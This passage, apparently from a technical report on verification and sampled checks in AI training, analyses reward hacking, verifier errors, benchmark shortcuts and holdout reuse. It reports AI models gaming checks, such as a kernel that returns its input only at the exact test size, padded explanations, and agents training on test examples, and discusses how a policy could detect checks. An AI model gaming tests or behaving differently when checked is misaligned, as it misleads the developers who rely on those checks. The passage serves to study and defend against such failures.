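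The researchers propose replacing the imitator with one that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what a person would do, instead of spreading probability over actions it cannot rule out. In theory this removes the problem, since the policy can no longer exploit the imitator's uncertainty. But computing the proposed imitator exactly takes too much computing power, and the researchers had no practical approximation to test it with.

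## How does optimisation find the inputs that checks rarely draw?

The bounds on Q(B) give the worst case for a policy at a given distance from D. A policy that drifted away from D at random would usually do much less harm, but training can steer a policy towards the violation set. How easily it does so depends on how rare the violations are and how much reward they earn.

### Searching and reweighting

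The simplest way to optimise is to draw many samples and keep the best one. Suppose a system draws k states uniformly from the million-state example and moves to the one with the highest reward. The 100 faulty states return 50 and all others return at most 1, so the system picks a faulty state whenever its sample contains one. For k = 10,000, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or 63%.

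The check of 3,000 states finds a faulty one only 26% of the time. An optimiser has the same chance as a checker of finding one on each draw, but it often takes far more draws.

Reinforcement learning shifts probability more gradually. A simple model of it multiplies each output's probability by e^(reward/T), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A lower temperature, T, means a stronger preference for reward. If every violation scores Δ more than every non-violating output, the odds of a violation rise by a factor of e^(Δ/T). With D(B) = 0.0001, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so violations reach half the total probability when Δ/T = ln 9,999, or about 9.2. The gap in the million-state example is at least 49, so any temperature below about 5.3 gives the faulty states more than half the probability.

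The reweighted distribution is the distribution that maximises average reward minus T times the KL divergence from D, so RLHF with its usual KL penalty would produce it if training worked perfectly.

| Violation rate under D | Draws for a 63% chance of finding a violation | Reward gap, in units of T, that gives violations half the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9.2 |
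| 1 in a million | 1 million | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 20.7 |

If violations are a hundred times rarer, blind search takes a hundred times longer to find one, but the gap needed for reweighting grows by only 4.6. Rarity under D therefore offers little protection against a strong preference for reward, even though it protects well against blind search.

Real training falls between the two, since it can only reinforce outputs that the policy has produced. A policy that makes 1,000 draws at a violation rate of 0.01% will probably produce no violations, so training has none to reinforce. With 100,000 draws, it will produce about ten.

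Both calculations also assume that violations score higher than everything else. Many tests only pass or fail an answer, so a wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a right one. Reweighting by reward would then leave the ratio of such wrong answers to right ones unchanged, although training a neural network can still change it.

### When wrong answers earn the same as right ones

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this case. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each response, for example by running tests on generated code, and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The paper divides responses into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the verifier accepts (H) and rejected ones (N), and assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. The violation set B is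 then H.

Average reward equals the probability that the verifier accepts a response, so it doesn't measure what share of accepted responses are wrong. But all responses depend on the same network parameters, so a change that makes one response more likely also affects the others.

To see which way q moves, let s_G be the gradient of the log-probability of correct responses, meaning the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Define s_H and s_N in the same way for the other two groups. Training follows the gradient of p, which works out to

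p(1 − p)·[(s_G − s_N) + q·(s_H − s_G)].

The share q grows when this gradient favours accepted errors over correct responses, that is, when it has a positive product with s_H − s_G. So q grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Moya and colleagues call the term on the left leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose rejected answers are badly formatted, correct answers are well formatted and accepted errors are formatted even better. Training that improves formatting would then help the errors most. The other term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because accepted errors also earn reward, so they contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they already are.

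After a clean sampled check, the relevant case is a very small q. Hack bias shrinks with q, so unless the two gradients differ enormously, the outcome depends on leakage. If leakage is positive, even a tiny share of errors starts to grow, and hack bias then speeds up the growth. If leakage is clearly negative, rare errors become rarer. A developer can't predict which will happen from a low violation rate before training, because leakage depends on the network and on what the rejected responses look like.

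The condition also describes only one moment in training, because the gradients keep changing. Correct responses do not necessarily become less common as q grows, since the verifier may be accepting more responses overall. Correctness falls only while the shift towards errors lowers it by more than rising acceptance raises it.

The first test of the theory used a small problem with 384 possible responses, where every probability could be calculated exactly. At the start, the verifier accepted two thirds of responses, leakage was −1 and hack bias was 4q. With q = 0.1, the sum of leakage and hack bias was −0.6, and correctness improved throughout. With q = 0.3, the sum was 0.2, and correctness rose at first and then fell. With q = 0.5, correctness fell from the beginning. A further test kept q at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected responses. When this moved leakage to −3, the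 decline disappeared, and when it moved leakage to +1, the decline came almost at once.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table of rules. The correct answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors before them, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After 20 rounds of training and 320 sampled responses, acceptance on test prompts had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted responses that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. The same thing happened in all five runs, and again with a second starting model, whose correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

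These errors were common before reinforcement learning began. The researchers had trained the model on examples of copying the hint, and more than half of its accepted answers were already wrong. The experiment shows how quickly reinforcement learning can amplify a shortcut the model already uses, but not how often it would discover a new one.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues proved that logs alone are not enough for a developer to notice this. The proof uses two hypothetical training runs with the same model, prompts, verifier and random seed. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the model makes the same update and produces the same next response. The two records therefore stay identical at every step, including every probability and gradient that anyone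 could compute from them. A monitor that uses only the record must give the same verdict on both runs, so it either raises a false alarm in one or misses the errors in the other.

Knowing that errors exist does not help to find them. For any accepted response and any monitor, there is a way to label responses as correct or incorrect that fits the record and makes the monitor wrong about that response with probability at least one half. An adjustment to training that relies on the record alone also cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct responses. If the accepted errors and the correct responses swapped roles, the record would be the same, but the adjustment would do the opposite of what the developer wanted.

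The result rules out a guarantee that covers every labelling consistent with the verifier. Monitors may still work, because people often know something about the task that the verifier does not test. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward. Audits of the policy's own responses can also add such knowledge by providing correctness labels. In the digit task, training that used labels for a random quarter of accepted responses ended at 95.2% correctness.

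### Comparing the training verifier with a better one

To measure the gap in less artificial training, researchers need a judge that training does not use. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model judged which criteria each answer met, and only its verdicts counted as reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three rejected it.

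When the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On medical questions with the weak judge, the share rose by about 25 percentage points for larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, as it did for the original 7-billion-parameter model.

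Before training, the researchers tested the judges on answers from the starting model, much as a sampled check would. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria. These figures are not directly comparable with the later ones, which are shares of new credits rather than of all criteria. New credits also tend to include more mistakes from the outset, because a judge's random errors are among them. The increase during training is better evidence that the policy was adapting to the judge.

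The mix of errors hardly changed during training, according to the researchers' classification of 53,447 cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, such as for meeting one half of a two-part criterion. This fits with training amplifying mistakes that the judge was already making. Quality also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, when the model was trained with the weak judge. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

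Even three strong models can agree on a wrong verdict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a task where a program can calculate the right answer. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. The model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every minimal set of features that forces a given decision and score each explanation exactly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on various flawed verifiers while tracking the exact score.

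One flawed verifier rewarded explanations for naming features that were enough to force the decision. Naming every feature always meets that test, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it named eight features when three would have been enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

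Before training, the researchers had also measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error before training | True score after training (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Naming sufficient features | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 13.2% | 0.692 |
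| The exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Only the decision, ignoring the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| The exact score, with some similar features merged | 3.0% | 0.844 and 0.806 |

The verifier with the most selection errors did not do the most damage, because it gave nearly every response full marks and so left 137 of 150 training steps with no reward differences to learn from. The verifier that merged similar features scored many explanations wrongly, but it rarely ranked a worse one above a better one, and training on it did little harm. The two verifiers that led to padding both overrated a behaviour the model could easily adopt. Arunkumar and colleagues could detect this in advance because they had included padded explanations in their test set. A random sample of ordinary explanations might have contained too few padded ones to reveal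 the flaw.

The damage was smaller when the researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment with different software, models and settings. The true score still ended below that of the exact-reward control in all ten runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

### A program that is right only on the test inputs

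In the GPU-kernel case, a model avoided the check without any training against it. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In each of KernelBench's 250 problems, a language model gets a working program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster version. The benchmark runs both programs on random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs agree to within a small tolerance.

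One benchmark problem is to write a kernel for ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so ReLU does not change them. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. The kernel passed the test and recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark.

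Here D is the distribution of tables of numbers between 0 and 1, and B is the set of tables with at least one negative number, so D(B) is exactly zero. A single test input has about 1.6 billion numbers, and none of them can reveal the fault. Negative values are common inside a real neural network, so nearly every table of this size would contain some, and Q(B) would be close to 100%.

The KernelBench prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, so the model had access to D. It did not have access to the numbers the benchmark would draw, so the bound on D(B) holds and only the step from D to Q fails, as in the million-state example.

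Zhang and colleagues regard this shortcut as deliberate, and the code supports their view. The kernel returned its input only if the table measured 4,096 by 393,216, the exact size in the test, and ran a correct ReLU routine for any other size. A model that had misunderstood ReLU would not have written a correct routine. Because that routine handled every other size, testing other sizes would not have exposed the shortcut.

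Another GPT-5.5 kernel failed because it calculated a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula needs fewer passes through memory than the safer method, but it can lose precision badly when the two quantities are close. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but the largest error was 0.236 when the researchers tripled them. The benchmark rewarded the faster formula and never drew the inputs that would have penalised it. Nothing in the code refers to the test, and human programmers make the same mistake, so this is a case of neglect.

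Zhang and colleagues ran every kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They kept the input sizes fixed because writing a kernel for one size is legitimate and often makes it faster. On 14% of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models had written a kernel that passed the original test and failed a new one. That figure includes numerical bugs, so it is not a rate of cheating. It also includes the 2.4% of problems that were also affected by a second change, a fairer speed setting for PyTorch. Multiplying by −1 caught the most failures, and only about 30% of those also appeared under one of the other multipliers.

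These tests missed some shortcuts. The researchers asked two language models to read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both models flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed those six, accepted two as legitimate and counted four as shortcuts.

| Model | What the kernel did | Why the tests missed it | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Matched predictions with the wrong targets when averaging a loss | The average of about a billion random entries barely changes | 8.3× |
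| GPT-5.5 | Stopped multiplying a row of numbers once the product reached zero | Products of numbers below 1 soon become too small to store | 4.3× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Divided by a constant instead of calculating a vector's length | The constant is right unless a cluster of data is empty | 1.1× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Started a recurrent network from zeros instead of random values | The starting values hardly matter after 512 steps | 1.02× |

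Not all four are clear cases. Kimi's kernel may contain a plain indexing mistake. GPT-5.5's early stop gives the right answer for all finite numbers, because a product that reaches zero stays zero. It fails only if an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row. The count of four may also be too low, since one of the two reviewing models flagged another eight kernels for incorrect algebra whose error happened to stay within the tolerance.

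For these four problems, the researchers removed the test inputs and settings from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels used the old shortcut. This would be expected if the models had been exploiting their knowledge of D, but four problems provide little evidence, and some of the shortcuts might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the original prompt.

Zhang and colleagues did not train any model on KernelBench, so their study shows that a model may exploit a distribution it can read about, not that training found a gap by trial and error. There was still some selection, because each model wrote five kernels per problem and was scored on the fastest one that passed. If a model took a shortcut in 10% of its attempts, at least one of its five kernels would contain the shortcut 41% of the time, and a kernel that does no work will nearly always be the fastest.

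### What more samples can catch

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench with measured speedup as the reward. They required each kernel to match the reference on 1,000 random inputs because they had found the 5 inputs used in earlier work insufficient. The table compares the 5-input and 1,000-input checks for several kinds of fault.

| Fault | Chance that 5 inputs catch it | Chance that 1,000 inputs catch it |
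|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 1% of inputs under D | 5% | more than 99.9% |
| Wrong on 0.01% of inputs under D | 0.05% | 10% |
| Wrong only on inputs that D never produces | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong on every input, but within the tolerance | 0 | 0 |

The larger sample is better at catching faults that D produces occasionally, and it lowers the zero-failure bound on D(B) from 60% to 0.3%. It doesn't help catch the ReLU shortcut, which would pass on any number of inputs drawn from between 0 and 1.

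The last row of the table also comes from KernelBench. The benchmark accepts any output within a fixed distance of the reference, so if the correct values are all smaller than that distance, a kernel can pass by returning only zeros. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two kernels that did this, even though nobody had trained or selected the model for passing the test. These kernels were wrong on the inputs that the benchmark drew, so a developer would have to change the tolerance or the problem to catch them.

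Training also exposed other weaknesses in the benchmark. In Li and colleagues' first training runs, 82 of 250 kernels moved their work to a part of the processor's schedule that the benchmark did not time, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18 times. Other kernels stored old results and reused them, or reduced the size of the problem. *CUDA-L1* is therefore better evidence than *KernelBench-Verified* of how training exploits a test, but most of the weaknesses it exposed did not involve rare inputs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, shows a similar pattern among AI agents. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, most often for calculating at lower precision than the task required. Many of the others interfered with the timing or reused stored outputs. Passing a test, on however many inputs, bounds only the kind of violation that the test measures.

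To catch the ReLU shortcut, a checker has to change D or use information that does not depend on the inputs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* offers both. It adds an optional generator that can draw from several distributions, including one between −1 and 1 that would expose the shortcut immediately. However, a policy can adapt to a wider distribution too. The announcement describes normally distributed inputs as the default, but the ReLU problem that Zhang and colleagues tested still used numbers between 0 and 1.

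The lab also recommends comparing each kernel's running time with the limits of the hardware. A real ReLU has to read 1.6 billion numbers from memory and write the results back. This takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the processor that Zhang and colleagues used, so a genuine 374-fold speedup would be possible only if PyTorch took at least a second. On a slightly older processor, the lab found that PyTorch took about 7 milliseconds to run the enlarged ReLU problem.

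## What happens when the same checks are used repeatedly during training?

The ReLU shortcut passed because the benchmark never drew a negative number, but reusing the same checks can invalidate the zero-failure bound even when the inputs in use follow D exactly. The bound assumes that training does not depend on which inputs the checker drew. If the policy can learn those inputs during training, it can pass every check and break the limit on every other input, like the reward function that a programmer corrected only on the sampled states.

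Neural networks can easily memorise a test set. As a sanity check, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained classifiers directly on their test data. Every network scored exactly 100% on two image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on three language tasks.

Most developers keep their checks out of the training data, but they often run the checks, change something based on the result and run the same checks again. Each result reveals a little about the sample, which loosens the bound.

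### When training learns only pass or fail

Suppose a developer trains a policy, checks it on n sampled inputs and learns only whether it passed every check. The developer uses that result to decide how to train the next policy, and repeats this for k rounds with the same inputs. Everything else that affects training, such as the data and the random seeds, is independent of those inputs.

The first policy cannot depend on the sample at all. There are two possible second policies, one for each answer, then four possible third policies, and so on. Over k rounds this makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 possible policies, and in principle the developer could list them all before the checker draws anything. Each policy on the list has its own violation set, fixed in advance. If its violation rate is at least p, it passes with probability at most e^(−pn). The probability that at least one such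 policy passes is no more than the sum of these probabilities (a step known as the union bound), so it is less than 2^k·e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives

D(B) ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every policy that passes in any round.

If training stops at the first pass, the list is much shorter. The developer reaches a given round only if every earlier policy failed, so there is one possible policy per round and k in total. The bound becomes

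D(B) ≤ (ln k + ln(1/δ))/n.

A developer might also keep training after the policy first passes, to improve it further, and stop at the tenth pass. The table shows the bounds for 3,000 checks at 95% confidence.

| Rounds (k) | Stop at the first pass | Stop at the tenth pass | Always run all k rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 0.18% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
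| 1,000 | 0.33% | 1.9% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.41% | 2.7% | no bound |

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general rule behind these figures. If everything an analyst has learned about a sample fits into k bits, the probability of a false conclusion grows by a factor of at most 2^k. The paper's SparseValidate procedure answers yes-or-no questions about a sample and shuts down after a set number of answers of one kind, much like stopping at the tenth pass.

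A training process could reach about half the violation rate that the bound for all k rounds allows. Suppose breaking the limit earns extra reward, and training works by trial and error on the million states. In each round, it makes the policy break the limit in a new block of 333 states and keeps the change if the policy still passes all 3,000 checks. The probability that a block this size contains no sampled state is (1 − 0.000333)^3,000, or about 37%. After 100 rounds, the policy will have kept about 37 blocks on average, so it passes every check with a violation rate of about 1.2%.

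A process that tries random changes and keeps those that raise reward without failing the check will gradually accumulate violations in the gaps between sampled inputs, even if nobody intends it to. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, make the same point about randomised algorithms in general. The guarantees for these algorithms usually assume that the inputs are independent of the algorithm's random choices, but ordinary feedback can break that assumption, for example when an optimiser calls the same randomised subroutine at every step.

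The two formulas hold only if training receives no information about the sample beyond pass or fail. If the checker also reveals how many of the 3,000 checks failed, each round has 3,001 possible answers instead of two, and the bound after 100 rounds rises from 2.4% to about 27%. If the checker shows the developer one failing input per round, a policy that breaks the limit everywhere can pass after 3,000 rounds by correcting one input at a time. Information can also arrive before the first round. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) point out in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that a language model may have memorised parts of a test set during pretraining, and counting the answers it receives later does not account for that.

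### When training learns the score

Developers usually see a score, such as the share of checks passed, and this reveals much more. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to exploit it in machine-learning competitions such as those run by the company Kaggle, where participants submit answers to n questions and see what share they got right. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject:

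1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers and note each score.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

By luck, each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on these particular questions, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n). With 4,000 questions, the number in Blum and Hardt's simulation, 1,000 random lists give a final score of about 61%. On new questions, the same method would be right half the time. The inflated score comes from a single adaptive step, since only the last submission depends on earlier scores.

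Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.01, there can be at most about 100 improvements, regardless of the number of submissions, k. This leaves relatively few possible sequences of published scores, and a union bound over them limits the error to the order of (log k/n)^(1/3). This bound depends on k only through its logarithm, whereas under exact scores the attack makes the error grow with the square root of k.

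The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far, and it assumes that participants do not pool information from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of samples needed to keep the error within a fixed limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

A checker can return a score for every submission if it adds random noise to each score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, took this idea from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. The checker adds enough noise that replacing any one sampled input would barely change the probability of any score. The developer's next policy then depends very little on any particular input, so it cannot fit the sample closely.

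In the majority-vote attack, the scores of random lists differ from 50% by only about 0.8 percentage points, and the attacker uses these differences. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 points hides most of them, so the final score falls from 61% to about 52%. The attacker would need about 27 times as many lists to get back to 61%. A policy that is 20 points better would still be easy to detect.

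The table shows roughly how many scores a sample of n inputs can support if each must be accurate to within a fixed tolerance.

| How the checker answers | Number of accurate scores |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, with all policies chosen in advance | Exponential in n |
| Exact scores, with each policy chosen after seeing earlier scores | About n |
| Scores with independent noise | About n² |
| Scores with carefully coordinated noise | Exponential in n, but too slow to compute |

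Answering 100 times as many adaptive questions requires about 100 times as much data if the scores are exact, but only about 10 times as much if they are noisy. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) later improved the bounds for noisy answers and extended them to other kinds of statistics.

A better algorithm probably cannot answer many more than n² adaptive questions. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n³ of them. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about n², which matches the number that adding noise can handle. Both results assume a worst-case analyst who knows the true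 distribution and chooses questions to cause an error. The Ladder avoids the limit because it solves an easier problem.

The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper, reveals information about hidden data mainly when the analyst overfits. The analyst can use a training set freely but can query the hidden set, called the holdout, only through an algorithm named Thresholdout. For each question, Thresholdout compares the averages on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. With n samples in the holdout, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, provided the analyst overfits fewer than about n² times.

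Dwork and colleagues tested holdout reuse on pure noise, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. Their simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most predictive, used the holdout to confirm each one, and then measured the combined classifier's accuracy on the same holdout. The measured accuracy was above 63%, although no classifier could truly exceed 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate. Thresholdout added less noise in this experiment than the proof requires, so the result shows that the method can work in practice but does not test the theorem's exact conditions.

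Adding noise works better for estimating an accuracy near 60% than a violation rate near 0.1%, because the tolerance has to be smaller than the rate. With independent noise, Dwork and colleagues' bound on the sample size grows as the tolerance to the power −2.5. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore requires on the order of 30 million inputs, before accounting for the number of questions. Revealing only pass or fail takes far fewer checks, since 72,000 are enough to certify a rate of 0.1% after 100 rounds.

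### How much overfitting researchers have found

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues pointed to Kaggle competitions in which scores on the reused test set were clearly too high. Later studies were more reassuring. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that developers had reused for years. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. Models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too.

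Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure how much choosing settings on the test set inflates scores. For each network, they drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared choosing the best one on the test set with choosing it on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but for 20 of the 24 pairs of network and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In theory, the effect should be small here, because the 30 combinations did not depend on earlier results and ln 30 is only 3.4. The study therefore provides little evidence about longer searches in which each attempt builds on the last.

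Bertran and colleagues tested such searches with AI agents that developed models on eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred attempts. Scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. The researchers think this is because successful strategies are short lists of familiar choices. To test this, they had a fresh agent rebuild each improved model from a description of at most 32 tokens, without access to the reused data. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

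When the scores were replaced with one bit per attempt, showing only whether the agent had beaten its best result so far, the agents did as well as before. This suggests that many developers could hide their exact scores with little loss in performance. Counting the possible sequences of bits also gave a guarantee. With 5,000 test examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the general bound is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, and the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

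The results changed when the researchers gave the agents the test examples and told them to maximise the score no matter what. The agents trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints they scored more than 10% better on them than on unseen data.

Scoring on several criteria also makes overfitting easier. Blum and Hardt had suggested that reuse often does little harm because researchers respond only to clear improvements over the previous best, as if they were using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi proved that this protection weakens when submissions can be best in many ways. If users can weight the criteria as they like, the sample size needed for k submissions grows as log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but as √k once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k.

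Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. Each submission used a random rule to decide which of two existing models answered each question, and the final entry combined the promising rules by majority vote. The benchmarks revealed a submission's results only if no earlier submission had beaten it on every criterion. Even so, on average across the benchmarks, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. The figure was 49% when the benchmarks revealed only new records in a single overall score. The attack used at least 2,048 submissions per benchmark, and they leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

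A policy trained by reinforcement learning can overfit more than the models in most of these studies. Human researchers and AI agents mainly chose among a few sensible designs and saw one overall result per attempt, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts all of a network's parameters in response to the reward on each input. If the rewards come from the 3,000 checks, one pass through them reveals 3,000 bits, and the union bound rises to 69%. After a second pass, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The policy may still behave well on new inputs, as trained networks often do, but its results on those checks can no longer prove that it will.

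### Fresh samples and held-out verifiers

The simplest remedy is to test the finished policy on inputs that played no part in training. If the policy passes on 3,000 fresh draws, this restores the bound of 0.1%, however many other checks the developer used during training. If it fails and the developer trains it again, the next final test needs another fresh sample and an allowance for the repeated attempts. A developer who plans for up to ten final tests can divide δ by ten, which raises the number of checks per test from 3,000 to about 5,300.

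Drawing a fresh sample in every round is often wasteful. Over 100 rounds, fresh samples would require about 760,000 checks to certify a rate of 0.1%, while a single reused sample of 7,600 is enough if the developer sees only pass or fail and stops at the first pass. The difference matters mainly when people have to label the test inputs, since a simulator can produce them with little effort.

Fresh inputs do not help if the verifier is flawed, because a policy that has learned to exploit the flaw will exploit it on new inputs too. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes two reasoning tasks on which training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated, because the model was using loopholes. A test set with the same loopholes could have hidden the gap.

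Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, therefore recommend evaluating policies with verifiers that are never used in training. Their survey covers about 150 verifiers for robots, including human judges, written rules and neural networks. At each checkpoint, a panel of held-out verifiers would re-examine the runs that the training verifier passed, and the developer would report the share that the panel rejects. They also propose dividing the policy's improvement as measured by the panel by its improvement as measured by the training verifier. A ratio of 1 means that both measure the same gain, and a negative ratio means that the policy got worse by the panel's measure. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, using exact correctness in place of a panel would give a ratio of −0.95, because correctness fell almost as much as acceptance rose.

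The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments played a similar role. When they trained on the weak judge's reward, that reward rose sharply, but the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. If a developer uses a panel's verdicts to choose between checkpoints, those verdicts become part of the training feedback, so the panel is no longer an independent check and the developer needs another panel to judge the result.

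Robotics researchers often attach an error margin to a verifier's score. They test the verifier on runs with known outcomes and choose a margin large enough to cover, for example, 90% of its errors. The margin will cover about 90% of errors on later runs if those runs come from the same pool. Wan and colleagues explain that optimisation breaks this condition. Training against the verifier produces more of the runs that it overrates, so a margin measured before training no longer covers the stated share of errors, and a corrected margin can fail again after the next round of training. Even just keeping only high-scoring runs changes the pool.

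No one knows how quickly this happens in robots. The accuracy figures Wan and colleagues collected all come from behaviour that was not optimised against the verifier, and no shared benchmark yet measures how easily a policy can exploit a verifier. Some methods update the margin as new outcomes arrive, but their guarantee holds only in the long run, not for any finite number of runs.

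## What if the policy can tell a check from ordinary use?

Fresh samples and held-out verifiers help only if the policy behaves in a check as it would in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency described in a notice of violation it sent the company in September 2015. The engine software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect the official test, in which the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. During the test, the software ran the emission controls in full, and the car met the limit on nitrogen oxides. At other times it made the controls less effective, and emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the limit, depending on the type of driving.

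A regulator who repeated the official test 3,000 times would have seen a pass every time. Every drive in B departs from the official schedule, so D(B) is zero, as with the ReLU shortcut.

Tests that differed from the official one exposed the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University measured high emissions from two models on the road. The California Air Resources Board then repeatedly ran one part of the standard laboratory schedule, which the official test never does, and saw emissions rise as the drive went on. A laboratory could therefore detect the software, but only with a drive that did not match the official one.

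Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently when it detected an emissions test. Training could unintentionally produce a policy that does the same with checks, if it penalises violations only in tasks that look like checks. In either case, the third assumption behind the sampled bound fails.

### How much a hidden trigger can conceal

Srivastava calculated how far such a switch can mislead a checker. Let ε be the probability that an input drawn from D turns the switch on, and δ_use the same probability for an input drawn from Q (δ alone is still the permitted chance of error). Every output has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the gap between the average loss with the switch on and with it off. The checker runs the model on n independent draws from D, sees only the outputs, and estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava proved that for every method of estimation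 there is a model on which the expected error is at least

(δ_use·L/4)·(1 − ε)^n.

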